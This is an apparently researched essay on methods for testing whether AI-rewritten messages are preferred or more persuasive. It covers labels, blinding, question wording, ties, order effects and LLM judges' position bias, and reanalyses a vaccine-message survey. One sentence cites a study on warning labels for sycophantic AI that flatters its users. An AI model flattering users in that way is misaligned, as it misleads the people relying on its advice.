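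| Share choosing the AI text | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Average of true and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 57.9% |
| Persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 52.4% |
| Literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 54.7% |

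The last column uses the same arithmetic as the reversal of lengths in the legal-writing study. Suppose the AI text has an advantage T from its wording, and a human label is worth B to whichever text carries it:

true labels: 0.5 + T - B

swapped labels: 0.5 + T + B

Averaging the two lines removes B and leaves 0.5 + T, the win rate expected from the wording alone. In all four rows, this average is within three percentage points of the win rate without labels, which is good evidence that the unlabelled comparisons measured raters' preferences between the texts and not their suspicions about who wrote them. For the rephrased introductions, T is about 2 points and B about 17, so the labels affected raters' choices far more than the wording did.

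A label that credits both a person and a model may reduce trust less than one that credits a model alone. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), average trust in comments written by people was 3.69 with a human label, 3.39 with "Human+AI", 3.06 with "AI+Human" and 2.93 with AI alone. A survey that labels a rewrite "AI-generated" therefore doesn't reliably show how readers would react to one labeled "written by our staff and edited with AI".

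### What labels do to persuasion

People can like a message less because of its label and still be persuaded as much. Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies. The message was labelled as coming from an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or had no label. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% interval -1.73 to 1.96), which rules out all but small effects. However, the messages relied on evidence, and the word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI.

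Studies of conversations have given mixed results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a model argue with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs. Whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to an "expert" made no significant difference.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found a clear difference on a subject closer to the vaccine survey. They recruited people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines to discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100 among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 among people who thought they were talking to a person. But the researchers had excluded 87 people from the second group because they doubted that their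 partner was human, so those who remained may have been more trusting. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the 13-point drop to about 9.

Labels can change what people think of a source without changing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), explicit warnings that an AI system tends to flatter its users lowered trust in it but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. A plain AI label changed neither. Noels and colleagues also report that readers in the GPT-3 vaccine study disliked messages labelled as AI-written. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes experiments on a separate outcome, openness, in which people were more willing to hear opposing views when they thought an AI had written them.

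So a label that lowers preference for a rewritten policy message by 17 points in a survey may barely reduce how persuasive the message is. The evidence on health messages is less reassuring.

### When to blind and when to label

If the question is whether ChatGPT improved the wording, raters should not know that it was involved. Any label mixes their opinion of AI into their rating of the text, and opinions of AI vary between groups and will change over time.

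A blinded result may not be enough to predict how the public will react, because a health department may disclose that it uses AI, or readers may suspect it even without a label. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no author, only 39% of readers thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

Researchers can answer both questions by randomly assigning some raters to see labels and the rest to see none. The labels should use the wording that the department would publish. They are also better tested on single messages than on pairs, because seeing "human" beside "AI" prompts raters to compare authors, which people don't do when reading a single tweet. Swapping the labels separates the effect of the text from that of the label, but it deceives raters, so researchers have to explain the deception afterwards.

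### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by questioning raters after their last choice, on a page that doesn't let them go back. An open question, such as "What do you think this survey was testing?", should come first, because an unprompted mention of AI is the best evidence that blinding failed. Raters can then see the pairs again and say which text, if either, they think AI produced, or answer "don't know".

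The basic analysis compares the share of correct guesses with 50%, leaving out "don't know" answers but reporting how many there were. A rate near 50% means raters couldn't tell the texts apart, but their suspicions may still have affected the result. Suppose 60% of raters would choose the rewrite on its merits, but a third of all raters guess at random which text is AI-written and vote against it. Their votes split evenly, so the rewrite's win rate falls to about 57%.

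Comparing the rewrite's win rate among raters who guessed right with its win rate among those who guessed wrong can mislead, because raters may base their guesses on which text they preferred. Suppose that 110 of 200 raters choose the rewrite and 90 choose the original, and that none of them thinks about AI while choosing. Asked afterwards, 70% of each group say that AI wrote the text they liked less. The rewrite's win rate is then 34% among raters who guessed right and 74% among those who guessed wrong, even though beliefs about AI affected no one's choice.

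| | Guessed right | Guessed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the rewrite | 33 | 77 |
| Chose the original | 63 | 27 |
| Win rate | 34% | 74% |

Every rater based their guess about which text was the rewrite on which text they preferred, although the results make it look as if recognising the rewrite turned raters against it. Excluding the raters who guessed correctly would distort the result further, raising the rewrite's reported win rate from 55% to 74%. A third factor can also influence both answers. For example, exclamation marks may annoy a rater and also suggest that ChatGPT wrote the text.

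In *LLM or Human?*, readers associated conciseness and engaging writing with abstracts they believed a person had written, but the researchers could not tell whether that belief made readers like the abstracts more or the reverse. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, debaters who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, but it was again unclear which caused which. Raters' guesses can reveal that blinding failed, but researchers need to assign authorship labels at random to measure the effect of knowing the author.

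### The vaccine survey's closing question

When Gullison and Fu finally revealed ChatGPT's role, they asked respondents how it would affect their opinion of a message. The average answer was 1.56 on the scale from -3 to 3, and 122 of 138 answers were positive. They conclude that attitudes to ChatGPT should not be a major concern for messages aimed at the general public.

The question can't support that conclusion, because respondents never chose between labelled messages. They predicted, in general terms, how they would react to a label they had not seen. Some may have been rating ChatGPT instead, and some may have wanted to please the researchers who were paying them. Zhu and colleagues found that workers on the same marketplace chose rephrased texts only 35% of the time when the texts were labelled as AI-produced.

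Gullison and Fu also found almost no correlation (0.06) between these answers and respondents' scores for the rewrites. This is also weak evidence about the effect of labels, since respondents made their choices before the survey mentioned ChatGPT. Gullison and Fu acknowledge that the results might differ if respondents knew in advance that ChatGPT was involved. They could have tested this by telling a random half of the respondents which message ChatGPT had edited. With 138 people making six choices each, this test would probably have detected a label effect as large as the one Zhu and colleagues found.

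## What raters are asked, and how their answers are scored

The closing question about ChatGPT was weak because respondents had to predict their own reactions. The main question in a preference survey can have a similar weakness, since raters asked which message is "more persuasive" may choose the one that moved them or the one that sounds more like an advertisement. Whether they prefer the rewrite can depend on which interpretation they use.

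### Questions that sound alike

Gullison and Fu asked which message respondents themselves found more convincing. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) gathered arguments on topics such as compulsory flu vaccination and asked raters which of two arguments most people would prefer. Both arguments in a pair took the same side, so raters couldn't just choose the side they agreed with. For Persuasive-Pairs, raters were told to choose the text with the more persuasive language and ignore whether it persuaded them, so exaggeration counts in a text's favour even if it puts the rater off.

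Other surveys ask raters how they would be likely to react. CIDRAP's *Credibility, tone important in vaccine-related social media posts, study finds* describes a study in which people saw pairs of vaccine posts and said which they would be more likely to engage with. They favoured factual posts over humorous ones.

An invented pair shows how far the answers can diverge. The original reads: "Flu put 212 people from this county in hospital last winter. Free flu shots at the Mill Street clinic, Saturday, 9 to 1." The rewrite reads: "Don't let flu ruin your winter! Protect the people you love with a free shot at the Mill Street clinic, Saturday, 9 to 1." A retired nurse might answer like this:

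| Question | Her choice | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more convincing to you? | Original | The hospital figure gives her a reason to go |
| Which would convince most people? | Rewrite | She thinks others care more about family than figures |
| Which uses more persuasive language? | Rewrite | It has commands and an emotional appeal |
| Which is better written? | Original | She dislikes exclamation marks |

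With 100 raters like her, the rewrite's win rate would be 0% or 100%, depending on the question. A win rate therefore means little without the question's exact wording. A clinic that wants more visitors could ask raters which message would make them more likely to come, although they would still be predicting their own behavior.

People can be poor judges of what influences them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI system changed people's attitudes and behaviour, such as signing a petition. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in attitudes (0.85) but not with the change in behaviour (-0.16). The second correlation has a p value of 0.70, which implies only about eight data points, so it is very imprecise, but it doesn't support using people's reports of learning to predict what they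 will do.

Quality ratings are also a poor guide to the size of a persuasive effect. Röttger and colleagues had blinded readers rate political paragraphs one at a time on scales from 0 to 100. Readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative than the same writers' own paragraphs. In the before-and-after test with other readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions only 1.41 points further, though the scales measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

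Asking about other people introduces a different error, because people tend to believe that messages sway others more than themselves. Communication researchers call this the third-person effect. The nurse's second answer may reflect her opinion of her neighbours more than any difference between the messages.

### Forced choices and ties

Some raters will see no difference between the two texts, but a forced choice makes them pick one anyway. Persuasive-Pairs omits a neutral option to capture raters' intuitions even about texts that are hard to tell apart.

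If a survey allows ties, the researcher must decide how to count them. Suppose 40 of 100 raters choose the rewrite, 30 choose the original and 30 call it a tie. Leaving out the ties gives the rewrite a win rate of 57%, and counting each tie as half a win gives 55%. Dividing the rewrite's wins by all 100 answers gives 40%, which a reader could mistake for a loss.

If raters were forced to choose and the 30 undecided ones picked at random, the win rate would be about 55%. But the undecided raters may all use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer text, and then the win rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Allowing ties keeps these near-guesses out of the count.

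But ties can hide small differences. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators compared the output of translation systems on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. They chose the middle option for 18.6% of Chinese-to-English pairs and 16.2% of English-to-German pairs. When they instead marked individual errors and the researchers computed scores from those, only about 7% of pairs tied.

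"No difference" is a useful answer for a health department because it means the department can keep the original text. Its survey should therefore allow ties and report the shares of answers favoring the original, favoring the rewrite, and finding no difference, so that readers can calculate whichever win rate they prefer.

### Adding up strength ratings

A strength rating after a forced choice can separate firm preferences from near-guesses. Combining the two answers into one score is harder, because the average score can disagree with the win rate. Suppose six of ten raters prefer the rewrite with strength 1, and four prefer the original with strength 5. The rewrite's win rate is 60%, but its average score is -1.4 when preferences for the original count as negative.

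The win rate counts every rater equally, but the average gives a rater who chooses strength 5 five times the influence of one who chooses strength 1, although nothing shows that the first preference is five times as strong. For example, if six raters prefer the rewrite at strength 1, four prefer the original at strength 5, and a 5 counts k times as much as a 1, the ratings add up to 6 - 4k. The average is then negative only when k is above 1.5. Whether the rewrite wins or loses on the average therefore depends on how the researcher numbered the scale.

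Some people also mark 5 out of habit, while others rarely go above 2. These habits affect every score a rater gives, so a few emphatic raters can dominate the average. The strengths are still useful. In this example, they show that four people in ten strongly disliked the rewrite, perhaps because it offended them, which a department would want to know. Reporting the win rate and the average together shows when they conflict, and counting the answers at each strength shows why.

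### Why the vaccine survey's scores had two humps

Gullison and Fu found that scores clustered around -4 and 4. The scoring method tends to produce two clusters even when respondents don't have strong opinions. But Gullison and Fu suggest that respondents rated the rewrites either very highly or very poorly, and mention polarised opinions as one possible explanation.

Respondents had to choose a message before rating the strength of their preference, and the lowest strength was 1, so nobody could score 0. If respondents with no preference all chose at random and marked a strength of 4, about half their scores would be -4 and half would be 4. A single scale from "A is much more convincing" to "B is much more convincing", with "no difference" in the middle, would let them report that they had no preference.

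Gullison and Fu describe the humps as a pattern in each respondent's average score, which would mean that some people consistently favoured ChatGPT's versions and others consistently rejected them. Their t test points to a different explanation. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of respondents gives the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the respondents' averages were spread:

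0.146 × √138 ≈ 1.7

If respondents' averages had clustered around -4 and 4, the standard deviation would have been about 4. Averaging six unrelated scores of -4 or 4 gives a standard deviation of 4 / √6, or about 1.6, which is close to the actual figure. The humps therefore almost certainly come from the individual scores, and most respondents probably chose the rewrite in some pairs and the original in others. The survey gives no sign of two groups with opposite preferences.

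The two humps also make the average of 0.107 hard to interpret, because an average near zero can mean that raters barely see a difference or that they disagree strongly. The Persuasive-Pairs paper gives the same warning about its own scores. Gullison and Fu report the average but not the win rate, so readers can't tell how often raters chose ChatGPT.

### Seeing both versions or only one

Survey raters see two versions of the clinic's post, and the second changes what they notice in the first, whereas someone scrolling past the post sees only one. Psychologists call judging options side by side "joint evaluation" and judging one alone "separate evaluation". In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) studied cases in which people's preferences reverse between the two.

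Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes two dictionaries. One has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other has 10,000 entries and looks new. People who see only one dictionary tend to value the undamaged one more, because they can judge a torn cover at a glance but don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. When people see both, they can compare the numbers and prefer the larger dictionary.

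Hsee (1998) found the same pattern with dinnerware. People who saw only one set judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, but people who saw both sets preferred the larger one. A 2023 replication was "mostly successful", according to its title as listed on Altmetric (*“Less Is Better” in Separate Evaluations*). In a review of many studies, Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein attribute such reversals to how easily people can judge each feature on its own.

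For messages, this explanation predicts that a polished rewrite that has lost useful content may do better alone than beside the original. Readers can judge a smooth, friendly tone without a comparison, but they are less likely to notice that the clinic's closing time is missing unless they can see the original. A pairwise test would then understate how well the rewrite does in real life, where readers see only one version.

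But a side-by-side comparison can also exaggerate small improvements. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people often compare options side by side but then experience only the one they chose, so they overestimate how much the difference will matter. A slightly smoother rewrite could win 70% of comparisons and have no noticeable effect on people who read it alone. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication with mixed results. People overestimated the effect of differences in amount, such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book, but not of differences in kind. None of these studies tested rewritten messages, so the predictions for rewrites are plausible but unproven.

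Song and colleagues offer more direct evidence that people notice different things when they see texts in pairs. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. In the side-by-side comparison, they also found serious mistakes in meaning that they had missed before. They had made the separate judgements a year earlier, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

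### The case for pairs and for single texts

Raters usually judge more consistently when they compare two texts than when they judge one at a time. Toledo and colleagues had people judge the same arguments both ways. For single arguments, they asked raters whether they would recommend the argument to a friend preparing a speech. Agreement between raters beyond chance was 0.42 for pairs and 0.1 for single arguments. When the researchers repeated 500 of the paired comparisons months later, the results correlated at 0.81 with the first round. For single arguments, the scores from one half of the raters correlated at only 0.53 with those from the other half.

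These figures are biased in favor of paired comparisons. The researchers had chosen arguments whose single scores already differed, and they drew the 500 repeated comparisons from those on which at least 70% of raters had agreed. Each comparison also had about 16 raters, while the half-groups for single arguments could have as few as seven. Still, the argument with the higher single score also won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs.

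Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, made a fairer comparison by having the same experts judge the same Chinese paintings under both methods. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on the ranking was 0.795 when experts compared pairs and 0.697 when they rated each painting from 1 to 5. Agreement was still higher with pairs when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Song and colleagues found only a tiny gain for translations. A simple side-by-side choice raised agreement from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German, but it cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

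Having one person judge both texts also removes differences in generosity between raters. Suppose ratings out of 100 have a standard deviation of 25, and one person's ratings of the two texts correlate at 0.5. If 200 people each rate one text, half of them the original and half the rewrite, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

25 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 3.5

If all 200 rate both texts, it is

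25 × √(2 × (1 - 0.5) / 200) ≈ 1.8

Halving the error without showing raters pairs of texts would take four times as many people. Showing each rater a single text is more realistic, since the public will normally see only one version. A researcher with a small budget can use pairs to find the promising rewrites and then show each of those alone to a separate group.

### Asking the same person twice

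Researchers who measure attitudes face a similar choice between comparing separate groups and questioning the same people before and after a message. Questioning the same people twice takes fewer respondents, but the repetition may affect their answers. They might stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or change it because they think being asked again means they should.

*Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023) tested ways of comparing how persuasive policy arguments are, using two experiments with American online panels. The first asked 1,969 people whether Washington, D.C. should become a state. Some answered once, either with no argument or with one argument built into the question. Others answered with no argument and then again after each of two arguments, shown in random order. The second experiment used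 the same design to ask 2,002 people whether the government should negotiate drug prices.

| Argument | Change in support, separate groups | Change in support, same people asked again |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. residents pay federal taxes | +5.6 points | +9.5 points |
| Some D.C. officials had corruption scandals | -2.2 points | -9.2 points |
| Negotiation could limit access to new drugs | -23 points | -51 points |

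A fourth argument, that negotiation could save people money, made little difference under either design because support was already above 90%. For the drug-access argument, support was 72% with separate groups but fell to 42% with repeated questions, a gap far too large to be chance. The gaps in the first experiment are less certain, with p values of 0.31 for taxes and 0.07 for corruption.

In their *Supplemental File for “Evaluating Methods for Examining the Relative Persuasiveness of Policy Arguments”*, McDonald and Hanmer also analysed only the first argument each person saw. Support for negotiation fell by 56 points when the drug-access argument came first, so the larger effect didn't depend on seeing several arguments. Apparently, having already answered the question once was enough to produce it. One explanation they give is that people who answer the same question again may treat it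 as a question about the argument. Someone who finds the point about new drugs worrying can only say so by opposing the policy.

Repeated questioning may not always have this effect. McDonald and Hanmer asked the questions one after another rather than spacing them out over the survey. They also cite a 2021 paper by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston; according to its title, repeated measures increase precision "without altering treatment effects". Röttger and colleagues also asked readers' opinions before and after each paragraph, but they used the same procedure for human and AI-assisted text. Their 1.41-point difference would therefore be unaffected if repeated questioning added a fixed amount to every change of opinion, but it would be inflated if repeated questioning exaggerated each change in proportion to its size.

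McDonald and Hanmer advise against back-to-back questions for estimating the effect of a single argument, but accept them in pilot studies that sort strong arguments from weak ones. Back-to-back questions can make that sorting less reliable too. In the test with separate groups, the tax argument moved opinion more than twice as far as the corruption argument, although neither effect was statistically significant. The two arguments looked equally strong when the questions were asked back to back.

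## Which text comes first

McDonald and Hanmer's respondents answered a question differently because they had already answered it once. Order can also affect answers within a single pair, since a rater has to read one text before the other. A position effect occurs when a text gains or loses votes because of its place in the pair. Survey researchers call a gain for the earlier option a primacy effect and a gain for the later one a recency effect.

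### Why the place matters

Comparing two texts takes effort, and a rater earning a few cents may not make that effort. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed a theory of order effects in which many people "satisfice", or settle for an answer that is good enough. A rater can read message A, find it convincing and click on it without considering message B. Others read both but give the second less thought.

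When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the later one has an advantage because hearing it interrupts any thinking about the first, and it is still fresh when the respondent answers. Raters in a web survey can look back, so memory should matter less, although two long messages may not fit together on a phone screen.

The first text also changes how people read the second. A figure that appears in both versions can surprise a reader only once, which helps whichever version comes first. But the second version is easier to follow because the reader already knows about the clinic and the date.

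*Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking* (Höhne and Lenzner, 2015) describes another theory, in which people think more about the first of several written options. This makes them more likely to choose it if agreeable ideas come to mind, and less likely if objections do. If the theory applies to vaccine messages, supporters of vaccination would lean towards the first message and sceptics towards the second.

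Höhne and Lenzner also tracked the eye movements of people using six-point agreement scales and got usable recordings from 75 of them. They did not read every option, which fits satisficing. Yet reversing the scale changed the answers only slightly, though the effect was larger when the options were listed vertically than when they were listed horizontally.

### How large the effect is in people

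The largest body of evidence comes from telephone polls. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup surveys, with an average of 853 respondents each. Interviewers read out two options, reversing the order for a random half of the respondents. Options did significantly better when read last in 19.2% of the experiments and when read first in 1.8%, the latter being no more than chance would produce. On average, moving an option from first to last raised its share by 2.19 percentage points. The effect was larger when the options were complete sentences and when many other questions had come before.

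Those respondents heard the options. According to Höhne and Lenzner, surveys that people fill in themselves mostly produce primacy effects, so a web survey should favour the first text. Studies of people comparing two written texts provide little support for this prediction.

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, had 270 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pick the best answers to questions from a forum for English learners. The answers were in random order for each worker, so position was unrelated to quality. When workers saw eight answers, they favoured those near the top. When they saw only two, they chose the second more often, which the researchers could not explain. Another 228 workers saw the answers listed by made-up popularity scores, and they chose the top one of two 58% of the time. However, the scores may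 have influenced their choices, and a preference survey doesn't show scores.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lean among paid annotators comparing two AI answers. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Excluding ties, the second answer won 53% of the time. Most of the gap came from tasks in which the winner was only "slightly better", as one would expect if position mainly affects close calls.

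But stronger models may have written more of the second answers. When annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, the second also scored higher more often, 39.3% of the time against 33.9% for the first. Wang and colleagues did not know whether the answers in the two positions were equally good, so they could not tell whether quality or position had raised both kinds of rating.

Other studies found an even smaller effect of order. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used comparisons in random order, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), 75 people judged 750 pairs, and the choice stayed with the same position 20% of the time when the texts swapped places. Random choice would pick the first text both times in about 25% of pairs. But a figure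 below 25% doesn't rule out a position effect, because people who mostly judge the content will rarely stay with one position.

In people, the effect of order is usually between zero and a few percentage points, and it can favour either text. A researcher therefore can't rely on a correction from another survey and has to show each text first equally often.

### The vaccine survey, recalculated

Gullison and Fu found a much larger difference. In the four pairs where the rewrite came first, it averaged 0.789 on the scale from -5 to 5. In the two pairs where it came second, it averaged -1.210.

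Let R be the rewrites' average advantage from their wording, and P the advantage of coming first:

rewrite first: R + P = 0.789

rewrite second: R - P = -1.210

Adding the two lines and halving the result gives R ≈ -0.21. Subtracting the second from the first and halving gives P ≈ 1.00. By this calculation, respondents slightly preferred the originals, and a message's position affected their choice nearly five times as much as whether AI had rewritten it.

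The small overall advantage for ChatGPT then comes from the uneven split. Four rewrites gained P and two lost it, so position added (4 - 2)/6, or a third of a point, to the average:

-0.21 + 0.33 = 0.12

This is close to the published average of 0.107. A few missing answers could explain the difference.

The calculation assumes that the four rewrites shown first were, on average, as good as the two shown second. The survey can't confirm this, because the order for each message seems to have been the same for all respondents. Gullison and Fu write that they randomised the sequence of A and B, but they also report that the rewrite came first in four of the six questions and second in the other two, and they recommend that future studies randomise the order "each time". They most likely drew the order once for each message when they built the survey. If the four better rewrites happened to come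 first, the scores would have been the same without any position effect.

Gullison and Fu report a p value of 0.0057 for the difference between the two positions. That value fits a comparison of six message averages, four against two, since treating all 800 or so answers as independent would have given a far smaller one. There are only 15 ways to choose which two of the six messages come second, so even if the two lowest-scoring rewrites were the two in second place, that would happen by chance one time in 15, or 6.7%. Their test gets below 5% by assuming that message scores follow a bell curve, and it estimates the spread of one group from two numbers.

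In a separate test, the six messages' averages differed by more than chance, with a p value below one in a billion. But wording and position changed together from message to message, so the test can't show which of them caused the difference.

The supposed effect is large enough to raise doubt. If every respondent had marked a strength of 3, a P of 1.00 would mean that the first of two equally good messages won 67% of the time. Burghardt and colleagues found that the first of two texts had an advantage only when the answers carried made-up scores, and even then it won just 58% of the time. Wang and colleagues found no such advantage. Differences in wording therefore probably explain part of the gap, although careless workers who always click the first option could also produce a large effect.

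A reader can still work out how much position effect it would take to change the result. Since position added a third of P to the average,

R = 0.123 - P / 3

This holds even if some rewrites were better than others, because R is their average. The rewrites' advantage disappears when P reaches 0.37. At a strength of 3, that means the first of two equal messages wins about 56% of the time. If being second helped instead, as it did for pairs of forum answers without scores, the rewrites did better than their published score. The survey therefore can't show which version respondents preferred on average, even before allowing for its small sample.

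### Drawing the order for each rater

Counterbalancing means showing each pair in both orders, to different raters chosen at random. Suppose six rewrites are exactly as good as their originals, and the first text in a pair wins 60% of the time. The table compares two ways of randomising.

| How software draws the order | Win rate with rewrite first | Win rate with rewrite second | Overall win rate of rewrites |
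|---|---|---|---|
| Once for each message | 60%, in four pairs | 40%, in two pairs | 53% |
| Separately for each rater and pair | 60%, from half the raters | 40%, from the other half | 50% |

Recruiting more raters doesn't help with the first method. Ten thousand people who all see the same four rewrites in first place will still give a result of 53%, with a margin of error so small that the false result looks certain. Six coin tosses split unevenly 69% of the time. An even split would correct the overall average, but each message's result would still be off by 10 points in one direction or the other, so a researcher could discard a good rewrite because it was shown second.

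Randomly choosing the order once for each message works better in a survey with many messages, because the errors from position tend to cancel out. With a 10-point position effect, the typical error in the overall win rate is about 4 points for six messages and 0.7 points for 200.

When software randomly picks the order for each rater, the two groups will rarely be equal. If 75 of 138 raters see the rewrite first and 63 see it second, the same 10-point effect shifts that message's win rate by about 0.9 points. Most survey software can assign equal numbers of raters to the two orders, which removes this shift. The data file must record which order each rater saw, or nobody can check the balance later.

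The software should also draw the order separately for each pair a rater sees. If a rater sees the rewrite labeled A six times in a row, the pattern makes its style easier to notice and weakens the blinding. Showing each rater the rewrite first in three pairs and second in the other three avoids this.

### The order of the pairs

The order of the pairs also matters, because raters get tired. The telephone experiments suggest that tired people rely more on an option's position. Burghardt and colleagues gave each worker only ten questions because they expected the quality of choices to fall in a longer task. Six pairs are unlikely to tire anyone, but raters for Persuasive-Pairs worked through batches of 90. If every rater in such a study sees the same message last, that message gets the least careful judgements.

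Earlier pairs can also change what people want from later ones, which researchers call carry-over. A rater who has just read a message with hospital figures may find the next one vague, and someone who has seen "Don't wait!" four times may be tired of it by the fifth. The last rewrite in the survey then loses votes it would have won if its pair had come first.

One remedy is to rotate the sequence, so that some raters start with pair 1, others with pair 2, and so on. Each pair then appears equally often in each position, but pair 2 still follows pair 1 for nearly everyone, so any carry-over between them remains. Shuffling the pairs separately for each rater is easier to set up and, on average, balances both the positions and which pair follows which.

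Shuffling also helps researchers detect carry-over. Each rater's first pair is free of it, and shuffling makes these first pairs cover all the messages, so researchers can compare the win rate in first pairs with the overall rate. With 138 raters, the first pairs give only 138 choices and a margin of error of about 8 points, so the comparison will reveal only large carry-over effects.

### A check for readers

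To tell whether position influenced a result, a reader needs the rewrite's win rate when it came first and its win rate when it came second. The average of the two is the win rate with position balanced, and half the difference between them is the position effect.

Suppose 150 raters saw the rewrite first and 93 of them chose it, while 50 saw it second and 25 chose it. The overall win rate is 118 out of 200, or 59%. The rewrite won 62% of the time when it appeared first and 50% when it appeared second. The balanced win rate is the average of those two rates, 56%, which is 6 points lower than when the rewrite appears first. Three of the rewrite's nine points above 50% came from the uneven split.

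Every message should have a score for each position, not only the survey as a whole. Gullison and Fu report a score for each position, but the scores come from different messages, so averaging them balances position but not differences between the texts. The word "randomised" alone doesn't show whether each message appeared in both orders, but "randomised for each participant" does. Researchers can also estimate the effect of order by including a term for it in a statistical model. *DIAL* (2026) describes this for the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into a strength score for each text.

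### When a language model is the judge

Researchers increasingly ask language models, rather than people, which of two texts is better. The order of the texts can influence a model's choice far more than it usually influences a person's. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) asked four models to pick the more persuasive message in pairs taken from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Only one message in each pair had persuaded the person who started the discussion.

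| Model | Correct, successful message first | Correct, successful message second | Average of the two | Correct, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 81.7% | 56.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.4% | 85.1% | 58.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37.6% | 78.1% | 57.8% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.4% | 84.0% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

All four models chose the second message much more often than the first. For Gemma, being second added about 27 percentage points to how often a message was chosen, while being the successful message added about 8. A researcher who always put the rewrite second would have seen it win easily, whatever it contained. The average of the results from the two orders almost matches the result in random order, as it should.

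These models are old or small by current standards, and stronger ones usually show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each model's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Among three newer reasoning models, the gap was 3.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 5 for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

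Judges also differ in which position they favor. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed with whichever text came second 794 times and whichever came first once. On a persuasion task in *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models chose the first option 45% to 58% of the time, and the other three leaned towards the second.

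A model's preference for the first or second text can vary with the question. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used a model to repeat comparisons from political science, swapping the order of the statements reversed 8.8% of verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another. The model leaned towards the statement shown second in the first study, but had almost no preference for either position in the other. It picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when given identical requests, so most of the reversals came from the swap rather than randomness in its output.

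The usual remedy is to put each pair to the model twice, once in each order, and average the verdicts. This is easier than with people, who would remember the pair, whereas a model starts each new request afresh. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs in both orders:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Rewrite both times | 40 |
| Original both times | 24 |
| First text both times | 30 |
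| Second text both times | 6 |

The rewrite would win 70% of the time if it always came first and 46% if it always came second, which averages to 58%. This average counts each of the 36 pairs that position decided as half a win, which pulls it towards 50%. The rewrite wins 62.5% of the 64 pairs with a consistent verdict, but leaving out the other pairs probably removes the closest contests. It is best to report both the 58% and the 62.5%, along with the share of pairs that position decided. That share ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%, across 27 runs analysed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026).

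Having the model score each text alone avoids the effect of which text in a pair comes first. Labruna and colleagues switched to this method, but its simplest form identified the successful message only 54 to 57% of the time. Scoring can also introduce a different position effect. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six models a list of possible scores with descriptions and found that some favoured scores near the top of the list and others those near the bottom. Averaging over a few random orders of the list removed much of the error. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for the models that had been strongly biased, since a model can be consistent across orders and still prefer different texts than people do.

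## Who the raters are, and whether they are reading

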